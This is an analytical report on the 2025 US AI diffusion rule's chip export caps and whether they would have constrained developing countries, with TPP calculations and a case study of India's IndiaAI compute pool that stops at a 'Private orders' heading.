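# Would the 2025 AI diffusion rule's chip caps have limited developing countries?

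## What the rule allowed and what became of it

The diffusion rule was a United States regulation, published on 15 January 2025, that would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could import through 2027. The Commerce Department withdrew it that May, two days before exporters had to comply, so no country ever reached a cap. Whether the caps would have limited developing countries is disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls, predicted in the rule itself, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that trade in AI chips would "continue largely unimpeded". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and several US partners protested, and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) lists the chip designer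 Nvidia among the opponents. The answer depends on how many chips each country's buyers wanted, whether they had the electricity and money to run them, and whether being on the restricted list would have deterred investors before the country came near its limit.

### Why Washington wanted controls beyond China

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers use them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) using large amounts of data, and then to run the finished model for users. A university group can do useful work with a few dozen chips, but training the largest models takes many thousands working together for months.

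American controls on these chips began in October 2022 with China. A year later, BIS extended them to more countries and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. BIS reasoned then that a hostile military could use even a small number of chips. With the diffusion rule, BIS sought to control large numbers of chips almost anywhere in the world.

Officials gave several grounds for this. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, according to press reports that BIS found credible. A trained model is even easier to lose than a chip, because a thief who gets its weights can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and mass surveillance. Since a model's abilities tend to rise with the computing power used to train it, an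 agency that controls where large clusters are built also roughly controls where developers can build the most capable models. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

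For all other countries, the rule was meant to limit the largest chip purchases. It is harder to say how far it would also have limited smaller ones.

BIS had reasons to limit the rule's reach. Officials wrote that the world could not realise the full benefits of AI unless vetted foreign organisations could obtain chips or models in large quantities, and that American developers might themselves need to build abroad. They put no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a company in Nairobi could have kept paying for an American model that ran on servers in Ireland. The rule also left renting raw computing power abroad largely unrestricted. But a company in an allied country that received chips under the allies' exemption had to certify that it would not rent a customer from outside the allied countries enough capacity to train a closed model with more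 than 10^26 operations, a scale that BIS associated with the next generation of models.

### The three tiers

Commentators sorted the world's countries into three tiers, a label that has stuck although the legal text works by lists and exclusions.

Tier 1 consisted of 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these places could receive chips there without a licence after certifying that they would meet a few conditions. BIS chose countries whose governments had measures against diversion (passing chips to forbidden users) and whose firms would use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. The World Bank classifies all 18 as high-income economies, so Tier 1 included no developing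 countries.

Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). China is the most important member, but the group also includes some very poor countries, such as Somalia and South Sudan. BIS left the strict existing controls on these countries unchanged.

Tier 2 covered all other countries, rich and poor. It included India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, as well as Switzerland, Singapore, Poland and the Gulf monarchies. Every developing country that was not under an arms embargo was in this tier.

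The rule's limits depended on who owned a company as well as where its chips were located. An Indian company's data centre in Frankfurt could not use an exemption that was open to a German company there, and a Kenyan subsidiary of a Chinese group counted as Chinese. An American or British company operating in Kenya had options that a Kenyan company lacked.

The rule covered only some of the chips that can run AI models. BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak rate of operations by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The new worldwide licence requirement began at 4,800 TPP per chip, or 1,600 for chips that pack their performance into a small area. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800. Exporters could still ship chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres to Tier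 1 and Tier 2 countries without a licence. Private companies in those countries could also import chips without a licence if they did so only to develop, assemble or store them before sending them on. This exemption protected the server factories of several Tier 2 countries. BIS did not count those shipments against any country's cap.

### Four routes into a Tier 2 country

A chip for use in a Tier 2 data centre could arrive by four routes. Only one of them drew on the national cap.

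| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Drew on the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exemption | Any owner without a Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million TPP per owner per calendar year (about 1,700 H100s) | No |
| Ordinary licence | Any owner without a Tier 3 parent | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 (about 50,000 H100s) | Yes |
| National validated end user | A vetted company from Tier 1 or Tier 2 | Per company and country: 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | No |
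| Universal validated end user | A vetted company from Tier 1 | 25% of the company's computing power outside Tier 1, and 7% in any one such country | No |

For a university, a start-up or a small cloud provider, the low-volume exemption was the route that mattered. It had no national cap, so a hundred unrelated companies in Ghana could each have used the allowance in full every year.

The conditions were mostly light. The buyer had to sign a certificate that it had not used up its annual allowance, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. A shipment of 3.2 million TPP, around 200 H100s, required advance notice. The buyer also had to tell BIS when it reached its annual limit.

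Two conditions were more restrictive. First, BIS defined the owner as the ultimate parent, so a conglomerate's six data-centre subsidiaries shared one allowance, and a ministry that bought chips for all of a country's universities would presumably have had only one as well. BIS did let an owner from a Tier 1 country count chips against the allowance of the separate organisation that operated them, so an American company could have supplied machines to many small operators without exhausting its own allowance on the first few. Second, the exemption excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country. A hospital or physics department that wants three servers commonly buys them from a local reseller. To use the exemption, it would have had to find an exporter willing to ship to it directly. If it found none, it would have needed a licence for a purchase that BIS itself regarded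 as harmless.

The rule also appears to have contained a drafting error. The section that created the low-volume exemption opened it to every destination outside Tier 3, and the official announcement described it the same way. But another section listed the only exceptions that exporters could use for AI chips bound for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, and it left out the low-volume exemption. Those groups contain Tier 2 countries, including Vietnam and Kazakhstan, that already faced licensing before 2025. Read literally, the list would have denied the exemption to small buyers in those countries. BIS clearly intended otherwise and would probably have corrected the text had the rule gone ahead, but an exporter's lawyer could not have been sure of that in the spring of 2025.

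An unvetted buyer who wanted more than the exemption allowed had to apply for an ordinary licence. Until licences for a country added up to its allocation of 790 million TPP, BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval, granting them unless it found a particular reason to refuse. After that, it would switch to a policy of denial.

BIS counted only chips it licensed from 2025 onwards, not those already in a country. Chips that later broke down, left the country or changed hands would drop out of the total. Each application had to include a purchase order or an equally firm contract, although the parties could make it conditional on the licence, and a licence normally lapsed after a year. These terms would have stopped speculators from reserving a country's share without a firm order, but they did not set any of it aside for local buyers. One large data centre serving foreign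 customers could have used up most of an allocation before a national laboratory had its budget approved.

The rule gave every Tier 2 country, from Fiji to India, the same allocation of 790 million TPP, regardless of its population or the size of its economy. A government could raise its allocation by up to 100% by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. When the rule was published, its list of countries that had done so was empty. A company applying for a licence could prompt the process by telling BIS that it wanted the higher allocation and naming the foreign officials whom American negotiators should contact.

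The treatment of Tier 1 companies without validated status is less certain. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a set of answers for exporters, any amount licensed to such a company would count against the host country's allocation. Yet one clause of the rule gave applications from companies with a Tier 1 parent a presumption of approval without mentioning any ceiling. On that reading, a British firm without validated status could have filled Kenya's allocation and kept building data centres there, while a Kenyan firm faced denial. The official announcement described the policy of denial as applying to the country as a whole, which suggests that the British firm would have faced denial too. BIS never had to decide such a case.

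A company that passed vetting could become a national validated end user in a given country and receive its own allowance there, separate from the country's allocation. By 2027 that allowance would have reached 5,064 million TPP, more than six times the national cap of 790 million. Several companies could hold this status in the same country, each with the full allowance. The national cap therefore limited licensed chips for owners whom BIS had not vetted, rather than the country's total computing power.

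The value of this route to a developing country would have depended on which companies could have passed. BIS called the application process intensive. The requirements covered ownership, personnel and supply chains, and included FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for its own cloud suppliers. Applicants had to disclose dealings with government and military bodies in Tier 3 countries. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed validation. A large Indian conglomerate or a listed data-centre group could plausibly have hired the people to do this. A new company with one site and borrowed money would have faced a serious cost before receiving any chips.

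**Universal validated end users.** Companies from Tier 1 countries could apply for a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside Tier 3. The obvious candidates were hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They could place at most 25% of their total computing power, including that of parents and subsidiaries, outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site.

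Because the limits were proportional, they were generous to the biggest companies. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Kenya, more than Kenya's entire country allocation, and none would have counted against that allocation. The 25% limit covered all of Tier 2 combined, so computing power that a hyperscaler placed in Abu Dhabi or Singapore would have left it less room to build in Lagos.

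### How BIS arrived at the sizes

BIS explained the allowances for national validated end users more fully than any other number in the rule. It estimated how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models over the following three years, then set the allowance at roughly the size needed 12 months, or one generation, earlier, so the allowance rose every quarter until 2027. A vetted company in India or Brazil would have stayed about a year behind the frontier if the forecast was right, and further behind if clusters grew faster than BIS expected.

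BIS gave much less justification for the two smaller limits. It described low-volume orders as well below what training a frontier model takes, and as posing no significant risk to national security. It wrote that the country allocation would still let buyers develop any model short of the frontier, and that the limit would reduce diversion and encourage companies to seek validated status. It published no calculation behind the 790 million figure and did not claim to have estimated what any Tier 2 country needed. For the allocation to encourage companies to seek validated status, it had to be small enough to constrain some of them.

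American agencies must estimate the paperwork that a new rule creates, and BIS estimated that this one would add 800 submissions. At first sight, this supports the view that the rule would have affected few buyers, because officials would have given a higher estimate if they had expected thousands of companies in more than a hundred countries to need licences.

The estimate is weak evidence, though. It counts forms, and one form could cover a single rack of servers or 50,000 chips. BIS gave no method, no period and no breakdown by country or route. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the rule's own terms. BIS remarked that exporters rarely have to submit anything when they use a licence exception, but the low-volume exemption required them to send in certificates for their shipments. A forecast of forms filed would also miss any buyer who looked at the requirements and gave up. Actual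 figures would have settled some of these questions. BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of each country's allocation it had licensed, but last updated it on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in print.

### The withdrawal, and the rules in force in late 2026

Commerce announced in a press release on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, though unenforced, and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. The replacement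 was slow to come. Press reports in March 2026 described draft rules that would have brought back licensing worldwide. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review on 26 February and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and removed the worldwide licence requirement that the country allocations relied on. The older licensing of Country Groups D:1 and D:4 returned, and BIS added five countries where it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with an American parent are exempt in those five countries if they file monthly reports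 (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). A data centre anywhere now needs a licence to supply more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies with a parent in China or another Tier 3 country. This closes a long-standing gap, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). For India, Mexico or Kenya, the new rules are far looser than the diffusion rule. They set no cap, and they require a licence only if the owner or a large customer has a Tier 3 parent. A Brazilian or Malaysian company that wants a few hundred chips is worse off, because it now has to apply for a licence, whereas under the diffusion rule it could have bought them with a certificate.

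## How many chips the ceilings meant, and how to test them

BIS wrote its ceilings in total processing performance (TPP) so that one limit could cover chips of very different speeds. A country could have filled its allocation with about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with fewer than 6,000 chips from Rubin, the generation Nvidia was selling by late 2026. Some critics took this to mean that the cap would tighten automatically every year. Whether it would have depends partly on how BIS counts computing power and partly on how fast each country's needs grew.

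### Counting computing power

The formula in BIS's rule is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these operations take up most of an AI model's computing time. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the speed listed on the chip's datasheet in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. The bit length is the number of bits used to store each number the chip multiplies. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but faster to process.

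*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates the TPP of the H100. The chip reaches 1,978.9 teraflops on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,978.9 × 8, or 15,831. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed a chip gains from handling smaller numbers. Where the formats give different results, BIS uses the highest.

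Recent Nvidia chips can skip some calculations when half the values in a block are zero, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled "sparse" speed that results. A technical note in the rule tells exporters to use the speed without sparsity for chips that offer both, so a country's allocation would have covered about 50,000 H100s. *Computational Resource Control* (2025), from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, argued early on that another note, which refers to the highest speed a manufacturer claims, might mean the sparse speed. On that reading, an H100 would have had a TPP of about 31,700, and the allocation would have covered only 25,000 of them.

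The same method works for later chips. The cloud company Verda lists the B200 at 4,500 teraflops on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia lists the GB300, a rack of 72 chips, at 1,080 petaflops (1,080,000 teraflops) on 4-bit numbers without sparsity, or 15,000 teraflops per chip. It lists each Rubin chip at 17,500 teraflops on 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Country allocation (790 million TPP) | Low-volume exemption (26.9 million TPP a year) | National validated end user in 2027 (5,064 million TPP) |
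|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,831 | 49,901 chips | 1,699 chips | 319,874 chips |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,944 | 747 | 140,666 |
| GB300 (one chip) | 60,000 | 13,166 | 448 | 84,400 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 5,642 | 192 | 36,171 |

A country that doubled its allocation by giving Washington the required security assurances could have had about 99,800 H100s or 11,300 Rubins. A national validated end user's allowance would have risen from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

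Nvidia sells its newest chips mainly in racks of 72. Under the low-volume exemption, a buyer could have bought six GB300 racks or two Rubin racks a year. A single rack of either kind exceeds 3.2 million TPP, the threshold for notifying BIS of a shipment. A university buying one rack would have been well within the exemption, but its supplier would still have had to notify BIS.

These were substantial amounts of computing power by the standards of early 2025. According to Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. His paper *The AI Diffusion Framework* (CSIS, 2025) describes a country's allocation as more than double that. That comparison counts chips. By BIS's measure, the allocation was more than six times as large, because an A100 has a TPP of only about 5,000.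 A developer that put all 49,901 H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, could have performed 10^26 operations, BIS's marker for the next generation of models, in about two months. At the same rate, one exempt buyer's 1,699 H100s would have taken nearly six months to perform 10^25 operations, the level Harithas gives for GPT-4.

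### Whether the cap would have shrunk

Harithas argued that the ceilings were less generous than they looked. He calculated that 50,000 H100s had the same TPP as 21,987 B200s or 13,192 GB300s. Assuming that chip performance would keep doubling every 1.9 years, a trend he took from the research group Epoch AI, he estimated that the same ceiling would allow 6,373 of the chips on sale in 2027. The limit for small buyers would similarly fall from 1,700 chips to 217.

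His forecast was, if anything, too cautious. He warned that new chips might arrive sooner or be faster than he projected, and Rubin came out in 2026 with a TPP about 13% higher than his estimate implies for a 2027 chip.

Harithas's chip counts are sounder than his conclusion that the falling counts would limit the computing power available to Tier 2 countries in practice. Each new chip is more powerful, and the permitted total stays at 790 million TPP. A hospital network that needed 2,000 H100s to run its models in 2025 could have got the same TPP from about 226 Rubins. The cap would have been no tighter for that network unless it wanted more computing power.

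Even so, a fixed amount of TPP does not always provide a fixed amount of useful work. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that the GB300 is no faster than the preceding GB200 on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and that its gains are in 4-bit arithmetic and memory. Nvidia's figures for the GB200 give a TPP of 40,000, so an allocation would have covered 19,750 of them. It would have covered only 13,166 GB300s, and the entire difference comes from counting 4-bit arithmetic. That counting explains a little under a fifth of the fall in the number of chips an allocation would have covered from the H100 to the GB300.

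A company that runs finished models may be able to use 4-bit numbers and get the full benefit, but a physics department that needs 16-bit numbers cannot. A country that filled its allocation with GB300s could have done only two-thirds as much 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic as with H100s. An allocation of Rubins could have done as much 8-bit arithmetic as one of H100s, but only 46% as much 16-bit arithmetic. A buyer who relied on 16-bit arithmetic could have avoided most of this loss by choosing B200s while Nvidia still sold them.

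*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) supports treating the formats separately. The study covered two decades of Nvidia's data-centre chips and found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years. It criticised estimates that switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers partway through, because the smaller formats can do less and the switch makes progress look nearly twice as fast. TPP corrects for most of this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length. The correction fails when a designer makes a chip unusually fast in one format, as Nvidia did with the GB300.

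Real programs rarely reach datasheet speeds. Patel and colleagues put the H100's best sustained speed more than 25% below the published one. They thought manufacturers might start publishing lower numbers, which would have allowed more chips under the same cap. The technical blogger chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, expected a Rubin rack to run most existing programs only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 rack, although its TPP is 2.3 times as high. If so, an allocation used for Rubins would have done only 64% to 86% as much work as one used for GB300s. For programs that developers tune for its 4-bit format, Nvidia claims speedups of 3.5 times for training and 5 times for running models. At those speeds, an allocation would have done more work if used for Rubins.

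All these effects are small compared with the growth in demand. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the computing needs of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months, which would have meant growth of 12 to 64 times over the rule's three years. Few developing countries were trying to train such models, so their needs would probably have grown more slowly, but BIS expected the most advanced AI to progress quickly. To keep pace, it raised the allowance for a national validated end user eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. The country allocation started a quarter larger than that allowance but did not change.

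How much the cap would have tightened therefore depends on what a country wanted to do with AI. For a government hoping to stay a fixed distance behind the frontier, the cap would have been about eight times tighter after two years if BIS's forecast was right, while a government that only wanted to keep a tax office's chatbot running would have seen no change.

The falling price of computing power would also have brought buyers closer to the cap. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled only about every five years, far more slowly than their performance. Together, these trends imply that the price of a given amount of 16-bit computing halves roughly every two years. If that continued, a ministry that could afford half of its country's allocation in 2025 could have bought nearly all of it in 2027 with the same budget. A cap that was too high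 to matter in the first year might therefore have mattered in the third.

### The cost and power of a full allocation

Harithas put the price of about 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Patel and colleagues estimated that a cloud company could use up a country's cap with a single cluster of 20,000 GB200s or 13,000 GB300s, an investment of around $1 billion. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but neither source says exactly what its figure includes, so the $250 million difference should not be read as the saving from buying newer chips. An investment of this size is ordinary for a large cloud company, as Patel and colleagues point out, but it is a great deal of money for most governments of developing countries. At $25,000 per H100, a small buyer would have needed about $42 million a year to exhaust the low-volume exemption.

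Estimating the electricity takes more assumptions. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts. Processors, memory, fans and network equipment roughly double that, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is reasonable for the computing equipment. SemiAnalysis gives 1,400 watts for a GB300 chip, but a GB300 rack shares more of the other equipment between chips. CSIS's figure of up to 130 kilowatts for a GB200 rack comes to up to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Allowing for the GB300's higher rating and some networking outside the rack, 2 kilowatts per GB300 seems about right. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 30% in a warm climate. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts.

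| Chip | Chips in a full allocation | Site power per chip | Power for a full allocation | TPP per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,901 | 1.82 kW | 91 MW | 8.7 million |
| GB300 | 13,166 | 2.6 kW | 34 MW | 23 million |
| Rubin | 5,642 | 2.5 kW | 14 MW | 56 million |

The Rubin figure comes from the manufacturer and describes a very large site with special power management, so a smaller operator would probably need more power per chip. Even at 3.5 kilowatts per chip, a full allocation of Rubins would need only 20 megawatts. Newer chips also lower construction costs. At an assumed round figure of $10 million per megawatt of computing equipment, a data centre would cost about $700 million to build for the H100s and about $260 million for the GB300s.

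This changes which limit a country would have reached first. A country with 20 megawatts to spare for AI would run out of electricity at 22% of its allocation with H100s and at 58% with GB300s, so the cap would be irrelevant. With Rubins, 20 megawatts would be enough for 142% of the allocation, so the country would reach the cap first even though its power supply had not grown. Harithas's shrinking cap is real in the sense that the cap would have become tighter relative to the electricity available.

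Announced projects are also easy to underestimate when they use newer chips. A 100-megawatt data centre full of H100s would slightly exceed one country's allocation. With Rubins, it would hold 5,600 million TPP, which is seven times the allocation and more than a national validated end user could have had in 2027. According to Nvidia, the Japanese company Noetra is planning a national AI centre with 27,500 Rubins, equal to almost five country allocations. Japan had no cap because it was in Tier 1. In a Tier 2 country, a centre of that size would have needed a vetted owner, but it would have fitted within one owner's allowance for the end of 2026.

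### The total room in one country

A country could have imported more chips than its allocation. For example, an imaginary Tier 2 country might have ten unrelated companies that each use the low-volume exemption in full every year from 2025 to 2027, one national validated end user, and one hyperscaler that owns the equivalent of a million H100s and places the permitted 7% of them in the country.

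| Route | Million TPP by the end of 2027 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 790 | 49,900 |
| Ten exempt buyers | 807 | 51,000 |
| One national validated end user | 5,064 | 319,900 |
| One hyperscaler | 1,108 | 70,000 |
| Total | 7,769 | 490,800 |

The total is almost ten times the country allocation. The ten small buyers together could have imported slightly more chips than all the buyers who needed an ordinary licence combined.

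Few developing countries could have come near this total. Each exempt buyer would have had to spend around $42 million a year on chips, far more than most small cloud companies and universities have. If each had used a tenth of its allowance, together they would have added only 5,100 H100-equivalents. The vetted company accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total, and many countries might not have had one. A hyperscaler could put up to 7% of its computing power in a country but did not have to put any there. Without the hyperscaler and the vetted company, the maximum falls to about 100,900 H100-equivalents.

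One buyer could not use another's allowance, so the cap could have stopped some companies even in a country with plenty of room in total. A local start-up that wanted 3,000 H100s in one year would have needed a licence for at least part of the order. If other companies had already filled the country allocation, the start-up could have been refused while a vetted competitor could still buy hundreds of thousands of chips. It could have rented computing power from that competitor, but at the competitor's price.

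### Testing the caps against real demand

Whether the cap would have limited a particular country depends first on how firm its demand for chips was. Installed chips are already running, ordered chips are under a firm contract, and announced chips have only been promised, often as a number of megawatts or dollars in a press release. Under the rule, a government that announced a gigawatt campus but had no firm order to attach to a licence application would have used none of its allocation. Installed and ordered chips give a reasonable minimum for demand, and announcements give a maximum that many projects never reach.

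The next step is to convert everything into TPP, which is easy when a buyer names the chip and the quantity. When the buyer gives only megawatts, the result depends on the chip generation, since the same site holds more than six times as much TPP with Rubins as with H100s. A megawatt figure may also describe the grid connection, the whole building or only the computing equipment. Part of the site may hold ordinary servers that the rule did not cover, so assuming that every megawatt powers AI chips gives an upper limit.

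Which ceiling applied depended on who owned the chips. The company that builds a data centre often owns none of the chips inside, because tenants commonly bring their own. An American hyperscaler's chips might have used none of the host country's allocation, while the same number owned by a local company could have exhausted it. If a project has not named the chips' owner, its use of the allocation can only be estimated as a range.

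The comparison has to stop at the end of 2027, because BIS set no figures for later years and said it would review the allocations annually. A campus due to open in 2030 is therefore poor evidence about this cap. Chips that arrived before 2025 do not count either.

Finally, even if a country planned to exceed the cap, the cap would have limited it only by being the binding constraint, meaning the limit the country reached first. Raising the cap alone would then lead to more computing power. A country with plans for 200,000 H100s, but money for 10,000 and electricity for 30,000, would gain nothing from raising a cap of about 50,000. If its government found a lender willing to pay for everything, electricity would still limit it to 30,000.

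Countries' purchases after May 2025 are the best evidence available, because no country cap applied. They reflect what companies wanted at actual prices, with the power and credit they could get. If a country had installed 3,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and had few orders outstanding, it would be hard to argue that a limit of 50,000 was about to stop it.

Chip purchases can understate or overstate demand. They may understate it where older licence requirements stayed in force, as they did in Vietnam and Kazakhstan, or where investors went elsewhere during the four months between the rule's publication and its withdrawal and did not come back. Chip shortages can also keep purchases below demand if suppliers serve their largest customers first. On the other hand, some buyers may have hurried to import chips because reports of new worldwide controls continued into 2026, which would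 make normal demand look higher than it was.

A large purchase after the withdrawal also does not prove that the rule would have prevented it. Under the rule, the same company might have applied for validated status, spread its orders over several years or rented from a hyperscaler. Some of the computing power would have arrived anyway, with a different owner. Purchases up to December 2026 cover only two of the rule's three years. A fixed cap would have been most likely to matter in 2027, and for that year there are only orders and announcements.

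## India: a public chip pool near the cap and private plans far above it

India's government runs a pool of AI chips that start-ups and researchers can rent at a subsidised price. Measured in TPP, the pool is about as large as the country allocation India would have had under the diffusion rule, although nearly half of the pool could have reached India without counting against that allocation. Private orders are much larger. In August 2026, one Hyderabad company ordered enough chips to exceed the allocation by itself.

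### The pool in early 2025

The pool is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that India's cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, then about $1.2 billion. Its first target was 10,000 chips. The government does not own the chips. According to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), companies bid to rent out computing time, the ministry approves those that meet its conditions, and the mission pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible users.

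Indian officials opened the first bids on 22 January 2025, a week after BIS published the rule. Ten companies had offered 18,693 chips. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament on 7 February that the bidders had already installed 14,461 of them, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). That was more than India's target of 10,000, and the rule could not have affected those chips because the cap did not apply to chips already in a country.

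The first-round offers included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so both have the same TPP. Together, these chips total about 228 million TPP, or 29% of the allocation.

Indian analysts were nonetheless worried. IDSA wrote in February 2025 that the rule posed substantial challenges for India's AI ambitions. Its main example was the 10,000-chip target, but 10,000 H100s would have used only 20% of the allocation, or 40% on IDSA's stricter reading of the formula. The same paper concluded that most Tier 2 countries needed less computing power than the rule allowed. IDSA had a stronger case about larger systems, for which it expected India to depend on private companies winning validated status. CSIS similarly expected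 the rule to hurt countries with many data centres planned for customers other than American hyperscalers, and named India among the countries whose AI plans depended on getting more chips.

Vaishnaw did not mention the rule when he announced the bids on 30 January, or in his answer to parliament a week later, although the question asked about future plans for AI hardware. His silence is weak evidence that the government was unconcerned, since a minister might well have preferred to raise the matter privately with the new Trump administration. The suppliers' behaviour is a little more informative. The ministry announced another 15,916 chips on 30 May, 17 days after Washington dropped the rule. The first tender took five months from the call for bids to their opening, so companies had probably prepared at least some of the second-round offers while the rule still stood.

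### What the pool amounts to in TPP

The second round brought the official total to 34,333 chips, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). A third round added 3,850, including 1,300 H100s from the supplier Locuz and 1,050 Google Trillium chips, as ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* reports. By March 2026 the total was 38,231, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

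These totals mix very different chips. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, publishes an undated table of 45,081 chips it has approved, by supplier and type. The figures below are the number of chips of each type multiplied by that type's TPP, which is calculated from manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | Number approved | TPP per chip | Total (million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 15,831 | 261 |
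| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 | 15,831 | 125 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 36,000 | 295 |
| Google Trillium | 5,548 | 14,700 | 81 |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 | 20,900 | 26 |
| Older or smaller chips from Nvidia, Intel and Amazon | 5,705 | 1,900 to 14,700 | 24 |
| All (before rounding) | 45,081 | | 813 |

The last group makes up 13% of the chips but only 3% of the computing power, while the B200s make up 18% of the chips and 36% of the computing power. The whole list totals about 51,300 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the country allocation. However, the list counts approved chips, which may not all have been delivered, and it includes 6,850 more chips than the March 2026 count. If the chips missing from that count were a typical mix of those on the list, the March pool would have totaled about 690 million TPP.

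### Whose chips they are

Two suppliers in the table, Ishan Infotech and Sify, offer capacity on Google's cloud. Their 9,056 chips, including all the Trilliums, total 119 million TPP. Google would almost certainly have used the universal route for these chips, so they would not have counted against India's allocation.

Four others (CMS, Locuz, Orient and Vensysco) list chips that Amazon designs and rents out through its cloud. Agrawal (2025) reports in the *Hindustan Times* that the early suppliers included resellers of Amazon's cloud. The Nvidia chips these four offer are probably Amazon's too. They come to another 123 million TPP.

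| Supplier | Chips | Million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta | 17,408 | 431 |
| Ishan Infotech and Sify, on Google's cloud | 9,056 | 119 |
| Four probable resellers of Amazon's cloud | 8,800 | 123 |
| Seven other companies | 9,817 | 140 |

Leaving out the American clouds reduces the pool from 813 million TPP to about 571 million, well below the allocation.

Most of the seven other companies would not have needed the allocation either. Six of them, including Tata Communications and Reliance's Jio Platforms, offer between 13 and 20 million TPP each, less than the 26.9 million one owner could import in a year under the low-volume exemption. The seventh, E2E Networks, offers about 50 million and could have spread its purchases over two years. To use the exemption, all seven would have had to buy directly from exporters, and Jio and Tata Communications would each have had to share an allowance with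 the rest of its corporate group.

Yotta, a data-centre company in the Hiranandani property group, was the only supplier in the pool that would clearly have needed either validated status or ordinary licences on a large scale.

### Private orders

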